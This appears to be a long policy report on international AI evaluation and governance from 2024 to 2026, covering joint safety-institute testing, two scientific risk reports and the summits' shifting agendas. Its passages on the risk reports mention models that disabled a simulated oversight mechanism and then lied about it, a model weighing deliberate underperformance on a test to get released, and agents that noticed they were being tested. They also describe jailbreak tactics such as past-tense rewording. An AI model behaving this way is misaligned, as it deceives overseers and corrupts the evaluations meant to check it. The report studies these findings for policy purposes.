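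Translation caused new problems because agents use software tools, which could fail if, for example, a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool. A few agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity for an application while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly". If models behave differently when they suspect a test, test results are less reliable evidence of how they will behave in real use.

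The British institute led the hacking part, and only Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests. They gave two open models ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or taking away a tool made no significant difference, which surprised the testers after the first exercise. Raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, made one model worse and left the other largely unaffected. The full report identifies the affected model as Model E, but *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, identifies it as Model F.

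Chance also affected the results. On the easier of the two hacking benchmarks, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 57%. A tester who tried each of those tasks once could easily have concluded that the model lacked an ability it had. Testers ran the fraud tests only once for each model and language, so small differences between languages mean little. Faults in the test computers also affected 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed, which may have made the models look less capable than they were.

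### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members listed eight points of agreement and five open questions in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and say how uncertain the results are. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm. This is a large gap because a government that sees only a score may not know how to respond.

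The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. It addresses the problem the three teams encountered in 2024. It advises evaluators always to mark answers in the same way, but to choose prompts according to their purpose. They should keep the prompts the same to compare models under identical conditions, but may need to adapt them to each model to find out what it can do at its best. If they adapt the prompts, they should record every change and its effect. They should also check a sample of the automated marks against human ones.

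The document covers only tests that software can mark, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out several kinds of evaluation that governments would need for the severe risks described at Seoul:

- red-teaming
- tests of agents, which show what a model can do over a long task
- studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, such as making a weapon
- tests of how a model tends to behave, including whether it deceives people

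The members wrote the guidance for independent evaluators, who will probably begin with automated tests, so it was sensible not to start with agents. They plan to turn to agents next.

Three institutes also published papers on the open questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little money or time to start with quick tests and to ask which decision the result might change. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold details such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. Canada's advice is sound, but it means outsiders will find it hardest to compare results for some of the gravest dangers.

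### New mandates in London and Washington

The UK and US institutes, which helped to found the field, have both changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than issues such as bias. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also emphasizes national security. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency.

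CAISI has nevertheless gained access to more models. The US institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has updated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A month later, CAISI's position became less certain. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and gave NIST only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this access would be used in CAISI's evaluations or be separate from them. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according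 to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing but might no longer be able to publish its findings.

The US administration settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that officials did not immediately explain how they would measure or report the results. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished in September. Without the methods, other institutes cannot compare their results with those of the US tests.

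That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

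There is a case for the request, since a government may want to repair its own systems before more people can use a new model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. But a British review is most useful before release, so even a short delay could make it pointless. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute could work with American developers again, but the episode showed that its access depends on Washington as well as on the companies.

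### Agreements between two countries

Two days after that report, the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a May 2024 partnership between their institutes. They promised regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, new risks and testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also work on compatible security standards and "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

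The most useful part may be an arrangement that lets the two governments share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. An institute that discovers how to get a model to help with a weapon cannot safely publish the method and may hesitate to send it to nine other Network members, but it can tell a close ally. However, members outside the Five Eyes, such as Japan and Kenya, may never learn of the finding even though their citizens use the same model.

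The United Kingdom reached a similar understanding on 12 November 2026 with Norway, which does not belong to the Network. The British institute and AI Norway are to share good practice in testing and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement also covers defence and computing infrastructure. The ministers committed only to explore these areas, subject to available resources, and stated that the text creates no legal rights or obligations.

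Such agreements are easier to reach than an agreement among ten members, and they can include countries outside the Network. They also depend heavily on the United Kingdom, which coordinates the Network and is a party to both. A cut to one institute's budget or access could therefore weaken several partnerships.

### Limits, and the case for measuring first

China's absence is the largest gap in membership. Members can test Chinese models whose weights are public, and Australia's institute ran its own tests in Mandarin in the second exercise. But members have no joint programme with Chinese testers through the Network and no guaranteed access to unreleased Chinese models. Meanwhile, the Chinese institute CAICT is building its own international pool of tests. If the two groups use different methods, each could distrust the other's results.

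Capacity is also uneven among the existing members. Singapore ran the main language tests in both later exercises, while most other institutes translated, marked and analysed. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and Canada helped to analyse the hacking results. These were real contributions, but they do not show that an institute can test a frontier model alone.

The Network cannot require a company to hand over a model, or require a member to publish a result or act on one. The British institute described no fourth joint exercise and no joint test of a model before release in its 2026 accounts of the group's work. The members have learned a good deal about testing together, but they have not yet used what they learned to reach a shared judgement about a new frontier model.

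The main reply to these criticisms is that governments need comparable measurements before they can set a common rule. Suppose governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on the reading benchmark. In 2024 the American team would have applied them to Llama and the British and Singaporean teams would not, though all three would have followed the rule correctly. Developers would also have had a reason to prefer the country with the least effective prompts. The Paris Call gives the Network a role and promises a standard format for findings, but that format will help much less if the results aren't comparable.

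This argument is strong for rules that depend on a test result but weaker for other rules. A government does not need an agreed score to require companies to report serious incidents, protect model weights from theft or give independent testers access, so the institutes' unfinished work is no reason to delay those requirements.

The Network has also been slow. It took 20 months to produce its first guidance, on how to mark a model's answers in the simplest kind of test. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate from the UN's scientific panel that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 7- to 32-fold in those 20 months.

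## Do governments share an account of the risks?

Governments have two international accounts of the risks of advanced AI but have not formally agreed to either. The *International AI Safety Report* began at Bletchley and concentrates on frontier AI. The UN's Scientific Panel published its first report in July 2026, and it covers a much wider field, including jobs and children's rights. Independent experts wrote both reports, which agree on most of the main points about severe risks, though the UN panel relied partly on the earlier report. It is hard to name a government decision that either report has changed.

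### The report commissioned at Bletchley

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Between the two full editions, the team published shorter updates, including one on how developers and public bodies were managing the risks.

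In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by governments. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. A government that nominates someone therefore takes part in the work without endorsing the findings.

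Advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report were nominated by 29 countries, including China, and by the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy economies). The United States did not nominate anyone, although it had for the January 2025 edition, and the published list includes no reason for the change. Several of the report's writers and senior advisers are still at US universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent comments. But the report lacks the backing of the US government, which matters because most of the leading developers are American.

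Bengio and colleagues record disagreement by describing the competing views. On loss of control, some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Describing both views is more useful than a compromise sentence that both sides could accept, but they do not say how many of the experts hold each view.

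### The UN's panel of forty

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel must present a summary to the Global Dialogue every year and stay "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It must not cover military AI.

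*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reported that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and include two each from the United States and China. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

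The panel's members first met in March and finished a preliminary report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. The panel also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs.

Much of the report concerns who controls AI and whom it serves badly. The United States and China own most of the largest AI supercomputers and produced most of 2025's notable models. American institutions made 59 and Chinese ones 35, compared with 13 from everywhere else. China made about a third of the models but had 15% of the computing power. 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

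Other findings concern harms that a report limited to frontier risks would leave out. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Translation software has translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. For many UN members, a mistake like that is a more immediate danger than a model that escapes human control.

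### Where the findings agree and differ

| Subject | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Scientific Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving; experts disagree widely about the likelihood | The risk grows as people give agents more independence; no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems |
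| Biological misuse | Models match or beat experts on many relevant tests; the effect on real attacks is uncertain | AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs; the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Cyber misuse | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack | Models can find and exploit serious flaws, which threatens critical infrastructure but also helps defenders |
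| Safeguards | Improving, but no combination is perfectly reliable | Insufficient even for closed models; developers have almost no control over models whose weights they publish |

The two groups' accounts of loss of control differ mostly in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues argue that a severe case would require an AI system to have the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity, such as access to cloud computers. They found early signs of the abilities in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what they had done. But models still lost track of long tasks. They also could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed cloud companies' identity checks.

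The UN panel focused on the lack of protection. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It did not estimate how close current systems are to causing a catastrophe.

The more reassuring judgement, from Bengio's team, is older. It uses evidence from before December 2025, so "current systems" means the models of that time. By September 2026, the leaders who backed the Norwegian and Finnish call were describing AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real computers.

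The five-month gap between the reports matters even more for hacking. According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work in one intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. In July 2026, the UN panel reported that a new model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best score on CyberGym, a test in which models must reproduce known software flaws, had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

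The same ability helps defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Neither group claimed to know whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The UN panel thought this would depend partly on how widely defenders adopt AI.

Both groups were less certain about biological weapons, because the most informative experiments on how much a model helps someone make one may break security laws or weapons treaties. Researchers instead measure how much a model helps with harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. One recent study found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help with such tasks. Earlier studies had found little or no benefit over using the internet alone, but they were small and tested weaker models.

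Results on written tests are more striking, with OpenAI's o3 model outperforming 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues could not say how much of an obstacle these remain. They also cited a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Their report covers biological weapons in far more detail than the UN panel's, which gave the subject only a short entry in its list of evidence gaps.

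Neither group considered current safeguards dependable. Users can sometimes get a harmful answer by putting the request in the past tense or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Bengio's team found that such attacks were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering both requests and answers, and watching for suspicious accounts.

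Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, wording that gets past one layer may well get past the next, so the true figure would be higher. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring and can often retrain it to stop refusing.

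### Evidence that may come too late

Both groups describe what they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to choose good rules, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may act only after the harm has happened.

If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the newest agents a year from now will handle tasks about three to eight times as long as today's can. Researchers can spend that year designing, running and publishing a single study of today's agents, and a law usually takes longer.

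Acting early has already caused difficulties. Some rules identify the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when they answer a question, which these rules do not count. Acting late can be worse where a decision is irreversible. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies.

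Waiting may not produce clear evidence, because models that recognise a test may hide what they can do. A few agents seemed to recognise that they were being tested in the institutes' joint exercise. Bengio and colleagues reproduce part of the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote during a test. The model wrote that the task might be a test and considered doing badly on purpose so that its developer would release it. However, written reasoning does not always reliably show why a model behaves as it does.

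The dilemma is easier to manage for measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, independent testing and monitoring after release. These would be worth having even if the worst risks turned out to be small, and governments would learn sooner if the risks were large. The UN panel listed several such measures and called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Deciding whether to prohibit a model's release is much harder, because a mistake in either direction could do great harm.

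### Independence, overlap and speed

Neither group is entirely separate from the institutions that support it. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The UN's digital technology office, which Amandeep Singh Gill heads, coordinates the panel's secretariat. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other help.

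To protect against interference, members of the UN panel have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on content. But the panel also called the UN the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and a UN platform a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may be right, though readers can reasonably give less weight to a UN body's opinion of the UN. The findings on hacking and safeguards don't raise this problem, because they rest on published research that anyone can check.

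The UN panel and the group behind the International AI Safety Report overlap considerably. Bengio leads the report and co-leads the panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report. The panel also cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

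There is still a good case for having both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. The report can examine frontier risks in more depth than the panel, which covers everything from farming to elections. The panel can present its findings to all 193 UN member states, most of which nominated nobody to the report. It also has a standing mandate, whereas the report depends on continued support from the countries behind it.

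An annual report is slow for a field in which test scores can nearly quadruple in a year. Both groups have tried to compensate with shorter publications. According to Mila, the UN panel plans briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports, and the next annual report is for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

Working faster leaves less time for checking, and the UN panel's first report has some careless errors. In the summary, the panel says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States, and compares with 1940. This mistake does not affect the findings on severe risks, but a similar one in a number about hacking or weapons would give a sceptical government an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

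### No recommendations, and no approval by governments

Both groups decline to recommend policies, which can frustrate ministers who have read hundreds of pages about a danger and want to know what to do. But experts from countries with very different politics can agree that a safeguard fails without agreeing on who should regulate it. If the experts also had to endorse a law, governments would have more reason to fight over who sat on the panel.

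The UN panel has not kept strictly to this rule. For example, it wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That was his own conclusion, since the panel had described the dangers of acting late but had not told governments to adopt any particular rule.

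The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, also avoids prescribing policy, but it gives governments a much larger role. Scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and government delegates then approve it line by line in a meeting with the scientists. The delegates accept the longer report as a whole. A government cannot easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates approved. But delegates can press for weaker wording, and each full assessment takes years.

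No government approved the text of either AI report. This allowed the UN panel to finish in three months and to write plainly about how much of the world's AI computing power is in two countries, which American and Chinese delegates might have disputed at length. The lack of government approval also leaves governments free to ignore the findings. A short summary that governments approved each year might give the findings more political weight, but only if the United States and China both took part and neither removed the parts it disliked.

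### Has either report changed a decision?

There is little evidence that the International AI Safety Report has influenced governments. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "an essential tool for policymakers" but did not name a policy it had changed. The first full edition came out just before the Paris summit, but France still widened that summit's agenda beyond safety.

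Several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report described those tests afterwards. The EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI came after the report's January 2025 edition. Their drafters may have used it, but the timing alone does not prove that they did.

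The UN panel has had less time. Guterres presented its findings on 1 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), and the Global Dialogue opened five days later. Delegations could quote the report in their speeches, but few governments could have reconsidered a national position in that time.

The reports may have had more effect on which risks people take seriously. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview published when the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. Five months later, the UN panel described similar behaviour to 193 governments. Experts from China, Russia, the United States and dozens of other countries broadly agreed on that text, though none could commit their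 governments to it.

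## Why did the Paris and New Delhi summits give less room to safety?

The host government sets each summit's agenda, and both France and India wanted to discuss investment and wider access to AI. This explains most of the change in Paris. The Trump administration took office too late to shape the Paris agenda, but its preferences probably influenced the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The later summits also had far more signatories than Bletchley or Seoul, and people still disagree about whether that was worth the loss of focus.

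### Paris: one strand in five

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chose India as co-chair. The five workstreams were public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Safety had been the main subject at Bletchley, but in Paris it shared one of the five workstreams with trust and security. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the signed text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

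The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but also open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists their other priorities, including jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the promises companies had made there. The only danger they committed to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and watch. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

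Governments at the Paris summit also did not propose any thresholds for severe risk. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by then, and the Paris statement includes no explanation of what happened to that plan.

Published counts of the signatories differ because governments kept joining. Business Standard reported 58 countries, the EU and the African Union. Climate Action later counted 61 countries and the same two bodies, and HRD counted 64 signatories in all. China signed, although it had signed none of the government texts in Seoul.

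Most of what France and its partners launched had little to do with frontier AI. The largest project was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meant to support digital public goods and reduce duplication between existing projects, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to track how much electricity AI uses. Both are reasonable projects for governments, but neither helps test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

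### Two missing signatures and a speech

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration, though their public positions were almost opposites. A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain wanted it to cover at least some of the risks more fully, and denied that it was following the United States.

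The US government did not immediately explain its refusal, but Vice President J. D. Vance had set out its general view in a speech to the summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised the EU's digital rules, and cautioned governments against buying technology from authoritarian states.

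Vance said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window" but that leaders should focus on the opportunity. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. This is a serious argument against some kinds of regulation, since a big company can afford more lawyers and testers than a new one. It is weaker against the Seoul commitments, which applied only to companies that chose to sign.

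### New Delhi: a text that almost anyone could sign

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars. One covered trustworthy AI. Others covered skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources", which meant making resources such as computing power cheaper and easier to obtain.

In the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They used the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. They also welcomed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The Commons could help governments that have no testers of their own, but the signatories did not say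 which dangers to test for and made no commitments about frontier models.

Governments had settled the wording of the New Delhi declaration before their leaders arrived, so what the leaders said there made little difference to it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, with a blank space for the number of countries.

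The longest published list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the UN agency International Fund for Agricultural Development. Lower figures come from earlier dates.

| Total | What changed |
|---|---|
| 88 | 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the text by 21 February 2026 |
| 89 | Bangladesh joined |
| 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, by 24 February |
| 92 | Colombia joined |

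The first figure comes from Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the second from a list reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026), and the third from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Comparing the embassy's list with the ministry's shows that the only additions were Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

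The countries that endorsed the New Delhi text include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that first agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with three at Bletchley.

AI developers made two voluntary commitments. One was to share anonymised information about how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. The other, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, was to work on evaluations in more languages and cultural settings, including datasets and benchmarks for languages that developers have neglected.

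The language commitment could make AI safer, because AI safety institutes found in joint tests that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. But its stated aim is for AI to work well across languages, and companies keep "flexibility" over which tests they use. Neither commitment resembles those made in Seoul, where companies agreed to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

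### Why Washington signed this time

The Trump administration still opposed foreign regulation of American companies at the time of the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration gave it almost nothing to object to. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. In Paris, governments had listed better coordination of international governance among their priorities, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "governance". Its signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and described nearly every project they mentioned as voluntary.

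Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi text is less clear on global governance than the Paris one and does not discuss national security, so it seems to fail both tests the British government had set a year earlier. The government may simply have seen no harm in joining 89 other countries. But signing in New Delhi makes it a little harder to believe that its refusal to sign in Paris had nothing to do with the US government.

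### Four summits compared

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 28 and the EU, chosen by the UK | Nearly the same group | More than 100 | At least 86 |
| Smaller meeting | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, with companies | The same leaders' group, online | No separate frontier-AI text | No separate frontier-AI text |
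| Main subject | Risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and governance | Access, growth, skills, science and energy |
| Signatories of the broadest text | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 60 at first, later 64; not the US or UK | 90 countries and two organisations |
| What governments agreed about safety | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | A description of severe risks, and a plan for thresholds | Praise for earlier summits; work on information integrity | Security matters; measures should be voluntary |
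| Company promises | Testing before release | Safety frameworks, with a deadline | None comparable to Seoul's | Data on AI use; tests in more languages |

Seoul kept Bletchley's format, according to a January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. The format combined a ministerial day for all the invited countries with a separate meeting for a smaller group of leaders, which did not include China's. The first two hosts could therefore seek a broad declaration from the full group and something more specific from the smaller one.

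### What explains the change?

Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain the wider agenda in Paris, but it probably affected the New Delhi summit. He took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and France had already added its tracks on work and culture by then, as Velasco and colleagues recorded that month. After two prominent refusals in Paris, India had good reason to write a text that the United States would sign, and the final version closely matches American preferences. The effect on New Delhi is an inference from the wording, though, because the published draft does not show who asked for which changes.

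One explanation that fits both summits is that the hosts wanted to attract investment in AI and did not want to emphasize to investors that the technology might be catastrophic. France announced €109 billion of private AI investment at its summit. India secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and $20 billion in funding for advanced technology companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026).

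But the United Kingdom also wanted AI investment in 2023, and it still held a summit about risk. A host can pursue both aims if it cares enough about frontier AI and has people who understand it. Velasco and colleagues pointed out that the early summits depended heavily on their hosts' priorities and expertise. The host's freedom to choose the subject is therefore a more basic cause than its wish for investment.

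Developing countries had good reasons to want an agenda less focused on safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Paris summit that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations were being left "out in the cold", according to the United Nations. A government whose citizens have little access to AI may see little point in a meeting about the dangers of models it is unlikely to build.

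These demands explain what France and India added better than they explain what the two countries left out. In May 2026 the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre asked more than 65 people from five regions what the next summit should cover. They wanted governments to deal with the harms of biometric surveillance, taking data without a community's consent, and data centres' use of energy and water, in addition to longer-term risks. Their most consistent priority was human rights, which the New Delhi declaration does not mention either. Most of them did not speak for governments, so their answers are imperfect evidence of what developing countries' negotiators wanted. But a summit for poorer countries could easily have included more about risk.

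There is less evidence for industry lobbying, though lobbyists rarely publish their requests. Many companies would welcome the phrase "industry-led voluntary measures", but developers did not all want the same thing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the risks. Vance, who wanted less safety regulation, thought some large companies were asking for too much of it.

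Safety may also have needed less room because the work had moved elsewhere. By the time of the Paris summit, the network of AI safety institutes and the *International AI Safety Report* both existed, and leaders do not need to discuss technical questions such as how to grade a model's answers. However, the endorsers in New Delhi mentioned neither the network nor the report, which would be odd if they were relying on either. Some of the unfinished work was also political. Testers can estimate whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but they have no authority to decide how much help is too much. Ministers had taken on that question in Seoul, and no technical body took it over.

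France later returned to the subject of severe risks in its Paris Call of November 2026, though it was still interested in investment. This suggests that a host's priorities can change fairly quickly when the dangers look more immediate.

### Wider support or a lost purpose?

Supporters of the broader summits can point to wider participation. Bletchley could be criticized for letting a small group of countries make decisions for everyone else. The New Delhi text has more than three times as many national endorsers as Bletchley's, and the Global Network Initiative says civil-society groups from poorer countries took part in a way they had not before. Wider participation matters because AI models are used almost everywhere. If governments ever agree on common tests or incident reports, countries that have been in the process for years may be more willing to adopt them.

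The broader summits also kept both the United States and China involved. China signed the Paris declaration, and both countries signed the New Delhi one. The US government might have stayed away from a 2026 summit limited to safety, which would then have had little influence over most of the leading AI developers.

The case against giving safety less room is that the summits served a purpose no other forum did. Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all dealt with AI, but none specifically with the most capable systems. The summits also stopped serving as deadlines. Companies had promised in Seoul to act before the Paris summit, but nobody in Paris made a comparable promise for New Delhi. When some companies missed the deadline set in Seoul, the governments in Paris did not name them or set another date.

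The critics have the stronger case about the declarations. Wide support is valuable when governments have agreed to do something, and the New Delhi endorsers agreed to very little. A text that Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States could all sign without changing any policy is weak evidence of cooperation. But it does not follow that the summits should have stayed small. Bletchley and Seoul had already combined a larger meeting with a smaller one, and the later hosts could have done the same while inviting more countries to the larger meeting.

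### The Oxford proposals

The most detailed plan for doing this is the memo by Velasco and colleagues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, led the work. Its 30 authors included Henry de Zoete, who had run the Bletchley summit for the British prime minister, as well as researchers from Chinese institutions and Google DeepMind. They did not all agree with every recommendation.

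They proposed two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with advanced AI and have a fixed core of governments, with the leading developers as members or observers. Governments would qualify by criteria such as their country's AI capabilities, its concentration of experts, and whether it has authority over a leading developer. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover the uses of AI in the public interest. The host would choose the subjects for Track 2 but could no longer drop frontier risks from Track 1.

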